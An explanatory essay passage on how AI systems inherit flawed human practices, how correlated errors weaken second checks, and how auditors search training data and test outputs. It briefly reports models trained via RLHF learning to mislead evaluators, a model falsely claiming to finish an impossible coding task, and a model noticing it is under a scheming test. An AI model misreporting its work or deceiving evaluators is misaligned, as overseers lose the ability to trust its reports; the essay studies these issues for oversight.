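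Chandna, Fluri and Carroll fixed these problems for the general reward model, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Training then raised the language model's accuracy from 49% to 72%. They didn't repeat the human evaluations or the programming experiment. The code had also cut off about a third of the programming problems, but in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?* they write that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect on programs.

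In a reply published with that critique, Wen's team defended the restricted reward models as realistic, because people with little time can't check a long text either. This argument partly applies to inherited errors, since a rater who shares a habit can't reward the better answer. But in the story experiment, the model usually couldn't find the right answer itself, so it had little to learn except how to sound convincing. The programming result is better evidence, though it comes from one small, old model and ten student evaluators.

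*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) applies the same argument to AI agents that do AI safety research. The researchers, from the UK's AI Security Institute, are most concerned about tasks where human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding what an experiment implies about a future model. Training agents on human approval would leave in place the errors that people don't spot, and further training could make these errors harder to find.

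This is an argument rather than a measurement, and Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many current errors are fairly easy to catch. In OpenAI tests they cite, GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing an impossible coding task 29% of the time, and anyone who ran the code could discover that the report was false.

Whole fields of research have shared mistakes. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the ether, although they had no good evidence for it. They eventually gave up the idea because of experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. Experts reviewing each other's work had missed the mistake for decades, so inherited errors are likely to last longest in fields where experiments are rare or their results are hard to interpret.

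### Mistakes that people wouldn't make

However, Bowkis and colleagues also point out that some AI errors may be hard to see because they don't resemble human ones. In their example, an agent writes a test for scheming (a model secretly pursuing a goal of its own) and names the file "scheming_test.py". The model might see the name and realise that it is taking a test. A human researcher probably wouldn't make this mistake, so a reviewer might not think to check the file name.

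Inherited errors are therefore not always the hardest to notice. A reviewer could miss the file name and an outdated dose equally often, but for different reasons. Any researcher will see the problem with the file name once someone points it out, and can fix it in seconds, but a doctor who was trained to use the outdated dose may reply that it's correct.

A checklist of typical AI mistakes could catch many of the odd ones, and a reviewer who finds one odd mistake knows to look for more. But people who follow a flawed practice won't include it in a checklist they write.

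### When the second checker misses the same errors

A common safeguard is to have a second person or model check the work. Suppose two checkers each miss 20% of errors. If their misses are independent, both will miss only 4%, because 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. But if they miss exactly the same errors, both will miss 20% and the second checker adds nothing. Between these extremes, the result depends on the correlation r between their misses:

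share both miss = 0.04 + 0.16 × r

With a correlation of 0.5, the two checkers together miss 12%, three times as much as the independent calculation suggests.

Adding more checkers doesn't solve this if they have a shared blind spot, an error they all miss for the same reason. Suppose every checker misses the same 10% of errors, plus its own random ninth of the rest, for a total of 20%. Two checkers together miss about 11%. Ten miss about 10%, and adding more can't bring the rate below that.

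A second check works well when the first model's error is unusual. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial with 72 doctors trained in AI. The doctors could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six cases, and three of the recommendations contained serious planted errors. One group also saw a traffic light for each recommendation and ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test. The light was based on the average accuracy rating from three language models of different families. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than doctors who saw only the recommendations.

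The result is encouraging, although the trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the general accuracy figure. The researchers had invented the errors, so the three models had a fair chance of spotting them. If all three had learned the same outdated practice as ChatGPT, the light would probably have been green, and the doctors might have trusted the bad advice even more.

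Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. In one set of results, from 71 models, pairs did so 60% of the time on average, compared with a third if they had picked wrong answers at random. In another, from 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% at random.

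Models from the same company or with the same design agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. One model from Google and one from Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

A second model can still catch many of the first one's errors. In Tan and colleagues' test, a large Llama model repeated few of a Qwen model's steady errors, partly because the comparison also counted questions that Llama got right. But when both models give the same wrong answer, their agreement makes it look confirmed.

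Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two independent models that are each 90% accurate will both be right on 81% of questions by chance, so simply counting agreements makes all good models look similar. The researchers used this formula instead:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

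A score of 0 means that two models agree no more than independent models with the same accuracy would. Among 130 models, the more capable ones were more similar, even when the researchers compared only models from different developers. Harder questions explained little of this trend, which was stronger in post-trained models.

Neither study shows that the models inherited these errors. Many models can choose the same wrong option because it looks like the right one. Mistakes in the reference answers could also explain part of the trend. When two strong models give the same answer and it is marked wrong, the test may be wrong, as it was for the hospital's second system.

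Kim and colleagues found a problem very similar to the hospital example when they used one model's answers to grade other models. Each grader overrated models less accurate than itself because it counted their shared mistakes as correct, and it underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong wherever its own were mistaken. Goel and colleagues had models judge written answers without an answer key, and the judges gave higher marks to models whose errors resembled their own, even after accounting for accuracy. A developer who uses a model to grade its possible successors could therefore reject the one that has dropped a flawed practice.

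These models are now old, but a newer test suggests that the problem remains. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, so on about 14% of questions the vote was wrong even though some model had the correct answer. The best model is a demanding comparison, since a user may not know in advance which one it is. Even so, the vote left many mistakes that it would have corrected if the models had erred independently.

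Correlated errors can also make combined evidence look stronger than it is. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten research papers by AI agents that each suggest a new model is safe. Ten independent papers would be strong evidence. But if all ten rely on the same false assumption about how models behave, they could all be wrong, even if a reviewer finds no mistake in any of them.

### Seeing the AI's draft first

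Human checkers start out with different blind spots from an AI system, but they may lose some of this advantage if they read its answer before thinking for themselves. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, develops a theory of how this could happen in safety engineering. An engineer who starts from an AI-written list of hazards may look only for hazards of the kind already on it. Siddique calls this narrowing the competence shadow, and divides it into four effects:

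- The list sets the scope of the search, leaving 80% of possible hazards within reach.
- The engineer spends most of the time checking the list, leaving 30% for finding new hazards.
- The engineer doubts any hazard that the AI didn't mention, and keeps only 70% of them.
- Managers see how fast the AI works and cut the time for the analysis to 60%.

These percentages are Siddique's estimates, chosen to be plausible, and nobody has measured them in safety engineering. The theory multiplies them together, which gives about 10%. An engineer who would find 85% of hazards alone then finds only about 8.6% of those the AI missed. If the AI finds 65% of all hazards, the total is:

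0.65 + 0.35 × 0.086 = 0.68

So the engineer and the AI together find 68% of hazards, fewer than the engineer would have found alone. On these assumptions, starting from the AI's draft does no harm only if the AI finds at least 84% of hazards by itself. (The paper prints 74%, which doesn't follow from its own formula.)

The largest loss comes from the second effect, which is also the most doubtful. Under the formula, an engineer with 30% of the time finds 30% as many hazards. People often find the obvious hazards early in a search, so the real loss could be much smaller.

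Siddique proposes that people do their own analysis before they see the AI's. In one version, the engineers and the AI work separately and someone then combines their lists. Siddique reports that this finds 88% of hazards, 20 points more than starting from the AI's draft, but the comparison is between three independent analysts and one reviewer. With three reviewers, the formula for starting from the draft gives about 73%. With only one independent analyst, the formula for separate work gives about 84%, slightly less than the 85% that the engineer finds alone. This can't be right, because adding the AI's list to the engineer's can't remove hazards from it.

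In another version, an engineer finishes an analysis and then asks the AI what is missing. Siddique's formula gives 90% for this version, which uses only one engineer. This figure also depends on guesses, including how willing the engineer is to accept the AI's suggestions.

Direct evidence that the order matters is mixed. In a randomised trial with 70 clinicians, those who saw an AI's diagnosis before making their own were right 85% of the time, compared with 82% for those who saw it afterwards and 75% for clinicians with only conventional resources. The AI alone was about as accurate as the clinicians who used it, so the trial is weak evidence about what happens when an AI leaves something out. Checking a list of hazards also differs from checking a diagnosis, because the reader has to notice what is missing.

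Working independently is still a sensible precaution, and it takes little extra work when the engineer was going to do the analysis anyway. But it can only preserve differences that already exist between the engineer and the AI. If both learned from the same handbooks, they may leave out the same hazard even when they work separately. Siddique's formula for separate analysis includes a shared blind spot covering 12% of hazards, so even an unlimited number of analysts could find no more than 88%. Siddique notes that new kinds of failure are often discovered only through accidents, sometimes years after engineers settled the design.

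## What can an audit of the training data find?

Reviewers who follow the same flawed practices as a model may never object to its output. But someone who already knows that a practice is wrong can search the training data for it, and may also find the corrected version there.

### Searching for a known practice

The old race-adjusted kidney formula and its replacement are easy to search for because each contains an unusual number, 1.159 in the old formula and 0.9938 in the new one. An auditor could count the documents that mention creatinine together with each number to estimate roughly how often each formula appears in a model's training data.

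Training data can run to trillions of words, so ordinary search is far too slow for an audit. The search engine in *Infini-gram* (2024) counts phrases and finds documents that contain several of them. Its index sorts every position in the text alphabetically by what comes next, so all copies of a phrase are side by side. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, compressed this kind of index to less than half the size of the text and built one for 46 terabytes of web pages and other training text. Counting a short phrase takes less than half a second.

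Someone still has to read a sample of the results, because many pages that contain 1.159 may be explaining why doctors stopped using it. If 30 of 100 sampled pages criticise the old formula, only about 700 of every 1,000 matches recommend it. This kind of search is also poor at finding omissions. For example, pieces of code that lack a bounds check share no particular phrase to search for.

Even an accurate count can't show how often a practice will appear in a model's output. In the Java study, for example, the models wrote more bugs than fixes although their training data contained more fixes.

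### Data Portraits

Al-Kaswan and colleagues searched that training data with a more compact tool, which Marone and Van Durme (2023) introduced in *Data Portraits*. The tool shows only whether a passage is probably in the data.

The tool ignores spaces and line breaks and cuts each document into consecutive blocks of 50 characters, called tokens in this tool. Mathematical functions called hashes convert each block into several positions in a long row of zeros, and the tool changes the zeros at those positions to ones. This row is called a Bloom filter. To check a passage, the tool applies the same hashes to every 50-character stretch. If any of the resulting positions holds a zero, the stretch does not match any of the blocks from the documents, and if they all hold ones, it probably does.

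Different blocks can share positions, so the filter sometimes reports a block that was never stored. A bigger filter makes this rarer. The filter for the Stack v2 has a false positive rate of 0.1% and takes up 90 gigabytes, compared with 68 terabytes for the code itself.

A passage must also be long enough to contain a complete block. In the worst case, it starts one character too late and includes only the last 49 characters of one block before the next one begins. The shortest passage that is certain to work is therefore:

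49 + 50 = 99 characters

Most one-line bugs are shorter than this, so Al-Kaswan and colleagues added surrounding code on both sides. But 99 characters contain only one complete block, and that block may not include the spot where the bug differs from the fix. If the difference is 20 characters from the middle, 20 of the 50 possible alignments miss it. The tool would then report that both versions are in the data when only one is. Some of the pairs the study counted as "both versions" may be such errors.

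### Starting from the output

An auditor who doesn't know what to search for can start with a model's answer. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that matches answers from OLMo, a family of models with public training data, to that data. The tool finds the longest passages in an answer that also appear word for word in the data. It keeps those that are long or contain rare words, and shows up to ten documents containing each one. Searching 4.6 trillion tokens takes about 4.5 seconds.

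The tool's developers warn that a matching document didn't necessarily cause the answer. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used the tool on moral judgements and found 86% of the matching text in the model's reasoning and only about 1% in the decision itself. The low figure is unsurprising because decisions are short, but it means the tool found little that bears directly on them.

Exact matching also fails when a model changes the wording, and a model that copies a bad habit into new code will usually use new names. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that renamed variables break up the matches, so OLMoTrace often didn't rank the true source first for passages of more than 15 tokens.

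### Finding wrong labels

In labeled data, an auditor can look for examples where a trained model confidently disagrees with the label. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) developed a widely used version of this method in *Confident Learning*. They train a model on part of the data, use it to predict the labels of the rest, and repeat this until every example has a prediction from a model that never saw its label. The threshold for each label is the average probability the models gave that label across the examples that carry it. The method flags a scan labeled "healthy" if its predicted probability of "ill" reaches the threshold for "ill".

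Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller applied this method to ten popular datasets in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021). Human reviewers confirmed an average of 51% of the flagged labels as errors, and the researchers estimated that at least 3.3% of all labels were wrong. Larger image models matched the wrong labels more often than smaller ones did, but did worse than the smaller models on those examples once the labels were corrected. Part of the larger models' apparent advantage had therefore come from reproducing mistakes.

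*Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) compared these methods and found that none was best in every setting. *Hard Samples, Bad Labels* (2025) points out that models tend to learn wrong labels during training, which makes the models less likely to disagree with those labels. It proposes training penalties that reduce this problem, but tests them on artificially added errors.

The methods work much less well when the errors follow a common practice. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 similar scans of ill patients, some with the label "healthy". If nothing in the scans shows which ones have the wrong label, a well-trained model gives them all the same probability of being ill. A simple detector flags any label that the model finds less likely than the alternative:

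| Scans wrongly labelled "healthy" | Model's probability of "ill" | Labels the detector flags |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70% | The 300 wrong ones |
| 60% | 40% | The 400 correct ones |
| 100% | 0% | None |

A detector that compares labels with a model's predictions can easily find errors when 30% of the labels are wrong at random. If all the labels share the same error, the model learns it as the rule, so its predictions match the wrong labels. If many but not all of the labels share the error, the detector can flag correct labels from careful doctors as mistakes.

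Confident learning can fail even when 30% of the 1,000 scans are mislabelled, because it assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true condition. A flawed practice often affects one kind of patient more than another. Suppose the 1,000 scans are all of women, and the dataset also has 1,000 scans of ill men, all correctly labelled and easy to recognise. The threshold for "ill" is then the average of 70% for the 700 women labelled ill and nearly 100% for the 1,000 men, or about 88%. None of the women's scans reaches it, so the method misses all 300 errors.

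### 400,000 pages checked by hand

*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) describes an audit of RVL-CDIP, a dataset of 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against tobacco companies, sorted into 16 categories such as letters, memos and invoices. Seven student volunteers spent about two years checking every page, and the audit found that about 10.5% of the labels were wrong.

The errors were systematic. Nearly a third of the pages labelled as letters were mislabelled, and 84% of those the team could reassign were memos. Models trained on these labels learned the same mistakes and repeated them with high confidence, so automatic error detection was unreliable. The best reported model scores 98.8% on the dataset's test, which is possible only if it reproduces most of the wrong labels.

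Some of the pages contained only a notice that the image was not available online. About three quarters of these pages were labeled "advertisement", presumably because the missing images were advertisements. The researchers trained 45 classifiers on the original labels, and every one classified all 54 such pages in the test set as advertisements, including 11 that had other labels. An automatic detector would be more likely to flag those 11 than the 43 mislabeled as advertisements.

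Most audits wouldn't need to check every page. An earlier sample of 16,000 training pages had an error rate of 8.1%, compared with 9.0% for the same kinds of error in the full check of the training set.

The dataset's creators never published definitions of the categories, so Larson and Leach had to decide what an error was before they could count errors. Scanned cheques, for example, appeared under both "budget" and "invoice". The researchers assigned them to "budget" because cheques were more common there.

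Training data can show that a practice is common, but an auditor needs outside knowledge, such as what later happened to patients, to tell whether it is wrong. Treating the majority as correct is a reasonable way to file cheques, but in medicine it would mean accepting an outdated formula for as long as most records used it.

### Tracing influence

A document can shape a model's answer even if the two have no wording in common. Influence functions try to find such documents by estimating how an output would change if developers removed one training example and trained the model again. The usual formula is:

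influence = g(output) × H⁻¹ × g(example)

Here g is the gradient, a list of how a small change to each of the model's internal settings would affect its penalty on a piece of text. If the gradients for the training example and the output point the same way, learning the example also made the output more likely. H describes how the settings interact. It is far too large to calculate for a language model, so researchers approximate it.

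Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested three of these methods. They trained small models with and without the sentences that should teach a grammar rule or a fact, and focused on cases that only the model trained with those sentences got right. A reliable method should rank those sentences among the most influential. They made up to 86% of the top ten results for the easiest grammar rule, but only 30% for the hardest. For facts, the best result was 35%.

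Some of the other results were still relevant, such as "The boy hurt his knee", which could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". But for this rule, a simple keyword search found the removed sentences every time. When the researchers traced facts in a model trained on Wikipedia, two thirds of the top results mentioned only half of the fact, such as Paris but not France.

These models were tiny, and results for larger ones are not much better. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a study of models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, in which documents supporting a fact reached the top 500 results in only 30–55% of cases. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that relying on one kind of method can give an incomplete picture, and that someone could choose whichever method supports the claim they want to make. Retraining can confirm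 a result, but it takes a lot of computing. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of grammar in small models, it took about 5,700 hours on specialised chips.

Influence functions are especially unsuited to tracing common practices. If 6,000 of 10,000 documents recommend an outdated dose, removing one of them lowers the share from 60% to 59.996%. Each document has almost no influence on the model's answer, although together they determine it. For now, auditors can use influence functions to choose documents worth reading, but not to establish where a model learned a flawed practice.

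### Who can look at the data

All of these methods require the training data, or at least an index of it, and most developers provide neither. When Al-Kaswan and colleagues looked at the 50 best models on EvalPlus, a coding benchmark, in October 2025, only two had open training data, both of them versions of StarCoder2. The developers of StarCoder2's predecessor had also released a Data Portrait and a full search index, according to *StarCoder* (2023).

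*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions about what they disclose. The questions about data cover its main sources, its mix of languages and subjects, and whether outsiders can get access to it. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41, though stricter questions and a different set of companies may explain some of the fall. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Training data was among the topics on which companies disclosed least. Companies that let people download their models aren't necessarily open about the data behind them. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all allow downloads, but their overall scores averaged only 30.

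Some developers publish a datasheet, which describes why and how they assembled a dataset. Definitions of the categories in RVL-CDIP would have saved its auditors a lot of work. But readers of a datasheet that lists "medical websites" among its sources can't tell which kidney formula those websites recommend.

Marone and Van Durme suggest that companies could publish a Data Portrait without releasing the text, since its filter stores only hashes. Someone trying to reconstruct a document would have to guess it 50 characters at a time. But if auditors were checking for a flawed formula, a portrait would probably confirm only that both it and its replacement are in the data, not which is more common.

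A company could instead run an auditor's searches itself and report the counts. Marone and Van Durme mention that researchers studying what GPT-2 had memorised asked its developers to search the training data for them.

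## Which tests of a system's behaviour reveal an inherited error?

Most auditors can't search a system's training data, but many can give the system inputs and study its answers. These tests can show that a system makes the same error as people in its field, but not where it learned the error. The source matters more to a developer who wants to fix the error than to a hospital deciding whether to buy the system.

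### Changing one detail

A paired test changes one feature of an input and compares the outputs. Economists have long used it to study employers, by sending out matching applications under different names and counting the callbacks.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* did the same with language models. The researchers invented pairs of candidates for about 6,000 real job postings. The candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. Each model saw one profile at a time and answered only "yes" or "no" to whether the candidate should get a phone interview. GPT-3.5 gave both candidates the same answer in 94% of the 24,024 pairs. In the other 1,396 pairs, it accepted only the white candidate 953 times and only the Black candidate 443 times.

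Pairs with matching answers don't show which group a model favours, so McNemar's test, a standard statistical test for paired data, ignores them. If b and c are the numbers of disagreements in each direction, then:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

For GPT-3.5 this comes to 509²/1,396, or about 186. Anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

A paired test changes one detail, such as a name, and compares the system's outputs. Nobody has to decide which candidates deserved an interview, so the test can reveal a bias that every recruiter shares. But the test misses errors that affect everyone equally. If a model recommends an outdated dose for every patient, changing the patient's name won't change the dose. A paired test on race would also have missed the flaw in the hospital algorithm that used cost as a measure of illness, because race wasn't one of that algorithm's inputs.

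The two versions can also differ too much or too little. If a model doesn't detect the difference, the test can't measure its effect. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. When asked to identify the group, four models recognised the Black, Arab, Asian and Hispanic versions almost every time. They recognised the white versions in only 8% of answers, and mostly answered that they couldn't tell.

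The male and female versions differed in name, title and pronouns, but also in descriptions such as "technical lead" and "people manager". All five models estimated higher average salaries for the male versions, by about 1% to 3%. Where the researchers could detect an effect of the name, title and pronouns alone, it explained between a third and three fifths of the gap. The descriptions explained the rest, and a recruiter might have reasons to pay a technical lead more than a people manager.

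What an audit finds also depends on which output it tests. When recommending jobs, the same models leaned only slightly towards management for men. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* found no model released since 2024 that significantly favoured men for interviews. An auditor who checked only who was chosen for interview could miss a bias in pay.

### How many pairs are enough?

Suppose a system accepts 50% of one group and 45% of another. If the auditor uses separate sets of résumés for the two groups, each group needs about:

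n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.45 × 0.55) / 0.05² = 1,560

The 1.96 limits false positives to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the gap. The test needs many résumés because some are stronger than others, and one group may get more of the strong ones by chance.

Pairing removes this source of noise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a general formula for paired comparisons. Suppose the answers differ in 15% of pairs, with 10% favouring the first group and 5% the second. The formula then becomes:

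n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.15 − 0.05²) / 0.05² = 463

A slightly more careful calculation for McNemar's test gives about 470 pairs. That means running the system 940 times instead of 3,120.

Small gaps take far more data to detect. With the same 15% disagreement, a gap of one percentage point takes nearly 12,000 pairs. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) notes that audits of language models typically use samples too small to detect subtle effects. Small audits also lose power if they use a continuity correction, the subtraction of 1 in the formula for χ² above. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* found that the corrected test needs noticeably more pairs than the uncorrected one.

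These figures assume that the pairs are independent. If an auditor tries 47 pairs of names on each of ten résumés, the 470 pairs may not be independent, because results from the same résumé may be related. Miller found that allowing for related questions made the margin of error on one reading test three times as wide, which is equivalent to losing eight ninths of the data.

Testing many systems produces false alarms, just as running many analyses does in research. With 14 unbiased models, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 51%. After *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* corrected for this, two of its results on race were no longer significant. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, applied a similar correction to a published ranking of nine models on 14,042 questions and found that three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models could have been due to chance.

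The hiring study ran its models at temperature zero, where a model always picks its most likely answer. This can hide a bias. If a model gives a candidate a 90% chance of an interview under one name and 60% under another, at temperature zero it offers the interview under both. Miller advises against changing the temperature just to reduce noise, and recommends reading the model's probabilities directly or averaging several answers. But if the finished product runs at temperature zero, the test should include that setting.

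An auditor can also check whether the test itself is reliable. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a method that compares two samples from the same model, where any difference must be noise, and also includes cases with a known effect. In a hiring audit, the auditor could submit the same résumés twice, then test a model instructed to favour one group.

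### Adding realistic details

Simple prompts can make a biased system look fair. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models résumés that differed in signs of race or gender, along with instructions not to discriminate. With simple prompts, the models showed almost no bias. They then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page to the prompts. In some versions, they told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

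With these details, gaps in interview rates reached 12 percentage points. Mistral Small's gap, for example, grew from 2 points to 11. The commercial models were GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are now old.

The gaps favoured Black candidates and women, so the models weren't copying the usual pattern of discrimination by employers. The researchers suspected that a company's statements about diversity might be responsible, but removing those statements made little difference, and the cause is still unclear. The experiment shows that a good result on simple prompts may not hold in real use, and the same could be true of tests for an inherited bias.

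An auditor who read the models' explanations one at a time would not have found the bias. The gap disappeared when the three commercial models had to explain themselves before deciding, but it came back when the researchers added the top 10% rule. Neither keyword searches nor a review by GPT-4o found any explanation that mentioned race or gender. Claude 4 Sonnet's reasoning didn't mention them either, even for the 63 résumés where changing the candidate's race or gender had changed its decision.

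Karvonen and Marks then reduced the bias by changing the models' internal activity. Using a separate set of invented scenarios, they measured the average activity for each group and found the direction in which the two averages differed. While a model read a résumé, they moved its activity to the midpoint between the groups:

new activity = activity − (position along the direction − midpoint) × direction

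This usually brought the gap below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. It also lowered scores on a general knowledge test, by less than half a point in two models and by 3.7 points in one version of Gemma 3.

Removing the activity linked to race also reduced the gap when the only sign of race was membership of an alumni group, for example from Howard, a historically Black university, or Georgetown. This suggests that the models' preference for Howard was at least partly a response to race, and not only to its location or courses. Outsiders can't run this check on most commercial models because it requires access to a model's internal activity.

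### Testing associations

An indirect test, such as Bai and colleagues' word pairings or Hofmann and colleagues' comparison of dialects, checks for a prejudice that a model doesn't state openly. These tests take only a few prompts, and a program can score them. Their weakness is that a stronger association doesn't always mean more biased decisions, as Bai and colleagues found.

Auditors can get closer to real decisions by examining the text a system produces before a decision is made. *Bias in the Tails* studied résumé summaries, distinguishing between facts in the résumé and the model's own evaluation of the candidate. The candidate's name mainly affected the evaluations. These differences were subtle, but they made later hiring judgments less stable.

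Auditors also need to check that a system isn't just repeating words they put in the test material. Keita and colleagues found that models described women with more words for warmth and fewer for traits such as decisiveness. But they had put stereotyped adjectives into the résumés, and the difference shrank sharply when they excluded those words from the count.

### Comparing judgements with what happened later

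An outcome test compares a system's judgements with later events. Obermeyer and colleagues used one when they compared patients' risk scores with their later health. Such a test can reveal an error that every expert accepts, as long as the outcome doesn't depend on the same flawed practice. Arrests, for instance, are a poor outcome for testing software that directs police patrols, because they depend on where police patrol.

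Outcome tests are often slow, and many outcomes are missing. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody can see whether that person would have come to court. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists the same problem in hiring, medical testing, child welfare, lending and financial auditing.

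Suppose doctors test 400 of 1,000 patients for a disease and find it in 80. Nobody knows how many of the other 600 have it, so the true total could be anywhere from 80 to 680. A system could do well on the 400 tested patients while missing the same sick people the doctors missed.

The standard remedy for missing test results gives extra weight to tested patients who resemble the untested ones. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that this often fails even when the records contain everything the experts knew. If doctors never test a certain kind of patient, the records contain no similar tested patients to weight.

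De-Arteaga and colleagues suggested using experts' agreement to fill in some of the missing outcomes. If several experts would consistently reject a case, the method assumes that its outcome would have been bad. This may be reasonable when the experts are right, but it is a poor way to look for an inherited error, because people who share a flawed practice also agree with each other.

Another way round the problem uses differences between decision-makers. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes studies of courts that assign defendants to judges almost at random. Some judges are more lenient than others, so similar defendants get different decisions. Here is an invented example with 1,000 defendants for each judge:

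| Judge | Released | Released and missed court |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 700 | 70 |
| Lenient | 900 | 130 |

The lenient judge released 200 more people, and 60 more missed court, so about 30% of the defendants whom only the lenient judge would release miss court. The auditor can use the same subtraction to find the average risk that a system predicts for these defendants. If a system trained on strict judges' decisions predicts an average risk of 60%, its prediction is twice as high as it should be.

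This works only if the two judges see similar defendants and the lenient judge would release everyone the strict one would. It also gives no information about the 100 people whom both judges would keep in jail. In medicine, a simpler solution may be to test a random sample of the patients whom doctors would normally not test.

The problem is harder when decision-makers act on information missing from the records, such as how a defendant behaved in court. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that an auditor may then be able to calculate only a range for a system's accuracy.

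### Using mistakes that people have corrected

If a field has already recognised a mistake, auditors can test a system for it without waiting for new outcomes. They can put the system in a situation where people used to make the mistake and check whether it gives the old answer or the corrected one.

Al-Kaswan and colleagues did this with Java bugs. They also recorded whether a model's five attempts included both the bug and the fix, which would mean the model could produce the correct line but didn't do so reliably.

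A program can score thousands of such cases. But counting only exact matches, as this study did, misses any correct line written differently from the historical fix. Sun and colleagues avoided this problem by running the code their coding agents wrote.

The same idea works in medicine. An auditor could give a model a Black patient's age, sex and creatinine level and ask it to estimate the patient's kidney function. The old and new formulas give different numbers, so the answer would usually show which one the model used. This is a stronger test than asking the model whether doctors should use the old formula.

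This method can't find a mistake that nobody has corrected yet. Testing with well-known corrections can also make a system look better than it is, because developers may have trained the model on them. An audit should therefore include obscure corrections, such as a small change to a specialist guideline.

### Planting errors for reviewers to find

A system's mistakes do less harm if someone catches them, so an auditor may want to test the whole review process. In a seeded-error test, the auditor plants known mistakes in the system's output and counts how many pass review undetected. The auditor must keep a list of the planted errors and remove every one before anyone acts on it.

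Suppose a hospital plants 100 errors in AI-written summaries. Fifty are slips, such as a wrong unit, and the other 50 are recommendations that follow an outdated practice. If reviewers catch 45 of the slips and 5 of the outdated recommendations, reporting only the overall rate of 50% would hide that they miss most of the outdated recommendations. Fifty errors of each kind are enough to show the difference, because the 95% confidence intervals for the catch rates are roughly 79% to 96% for the slips and 4% to 21% for the outdated recommendations.

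The results also give a rough estimate of how many real errors remain. If reviewers catch 10% of the planted outdated recommendations and find three real ones, there were probably about 30 real ones in total, so about 27 remain. This assumes that planted and real errors are equally hard to notice.

Qazi and colleagues' trial of a traffic-light warning is a real example, although the doctors hadn't learned the planted errors in training.

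Planting an inherited error is difficult because someone has to know that the practice is wrong. One solution is to use practices that a field has only recently abandoned. Many reviewers will have trained before the change, and the auditor can cite the new guidance as proof of the error.

### Asking people from outside the field

Some flawed practices are so widely accepted that nobody in the field would think to plant them as errors in a test. People from another country, profession or school of thought may notice them. In a blind review, these outsiders judge a mix of AI and human answers. They don't know which answers came from an AI or what local practice recommends, so they can't mark an answer down because an AI wrote it or defer to a famous hospital.

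An outsider may question an outdated dose because nobody uses it where they work. They may also question a sound practice because it is unfamiliar, so their objections need checking, ideally against outcomes. They will miss any mistake that people in their own field also make.

Alemohammad and colleagues came close to such a review, but their experts weren't outsiders. They compared models' citations with those of experts who couldn't see the real authors or citation counts. The experts didn't share the models' preference for certain papers, which suggested that the preference wasn't just good judgement.

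### Repeating and rewording the questions

Any of these tests can mislead if the auditor asks each question only once. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people would find easy, such as counting coffee mugs without steam. The prompts came in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a group.

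The same models reached 100% when given several chances, so they could answer the questions, but not reliably. The researchers built the test from questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so the 86% isn't a typical score for easy questions.

Auditors can find more errors by varying the wording of their tests. If an error appears with one wording in five, a single test has a 20% chance of finding it, and five tests with independently chosen wordings have a 67% chance.

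### When the grader has the same flaw

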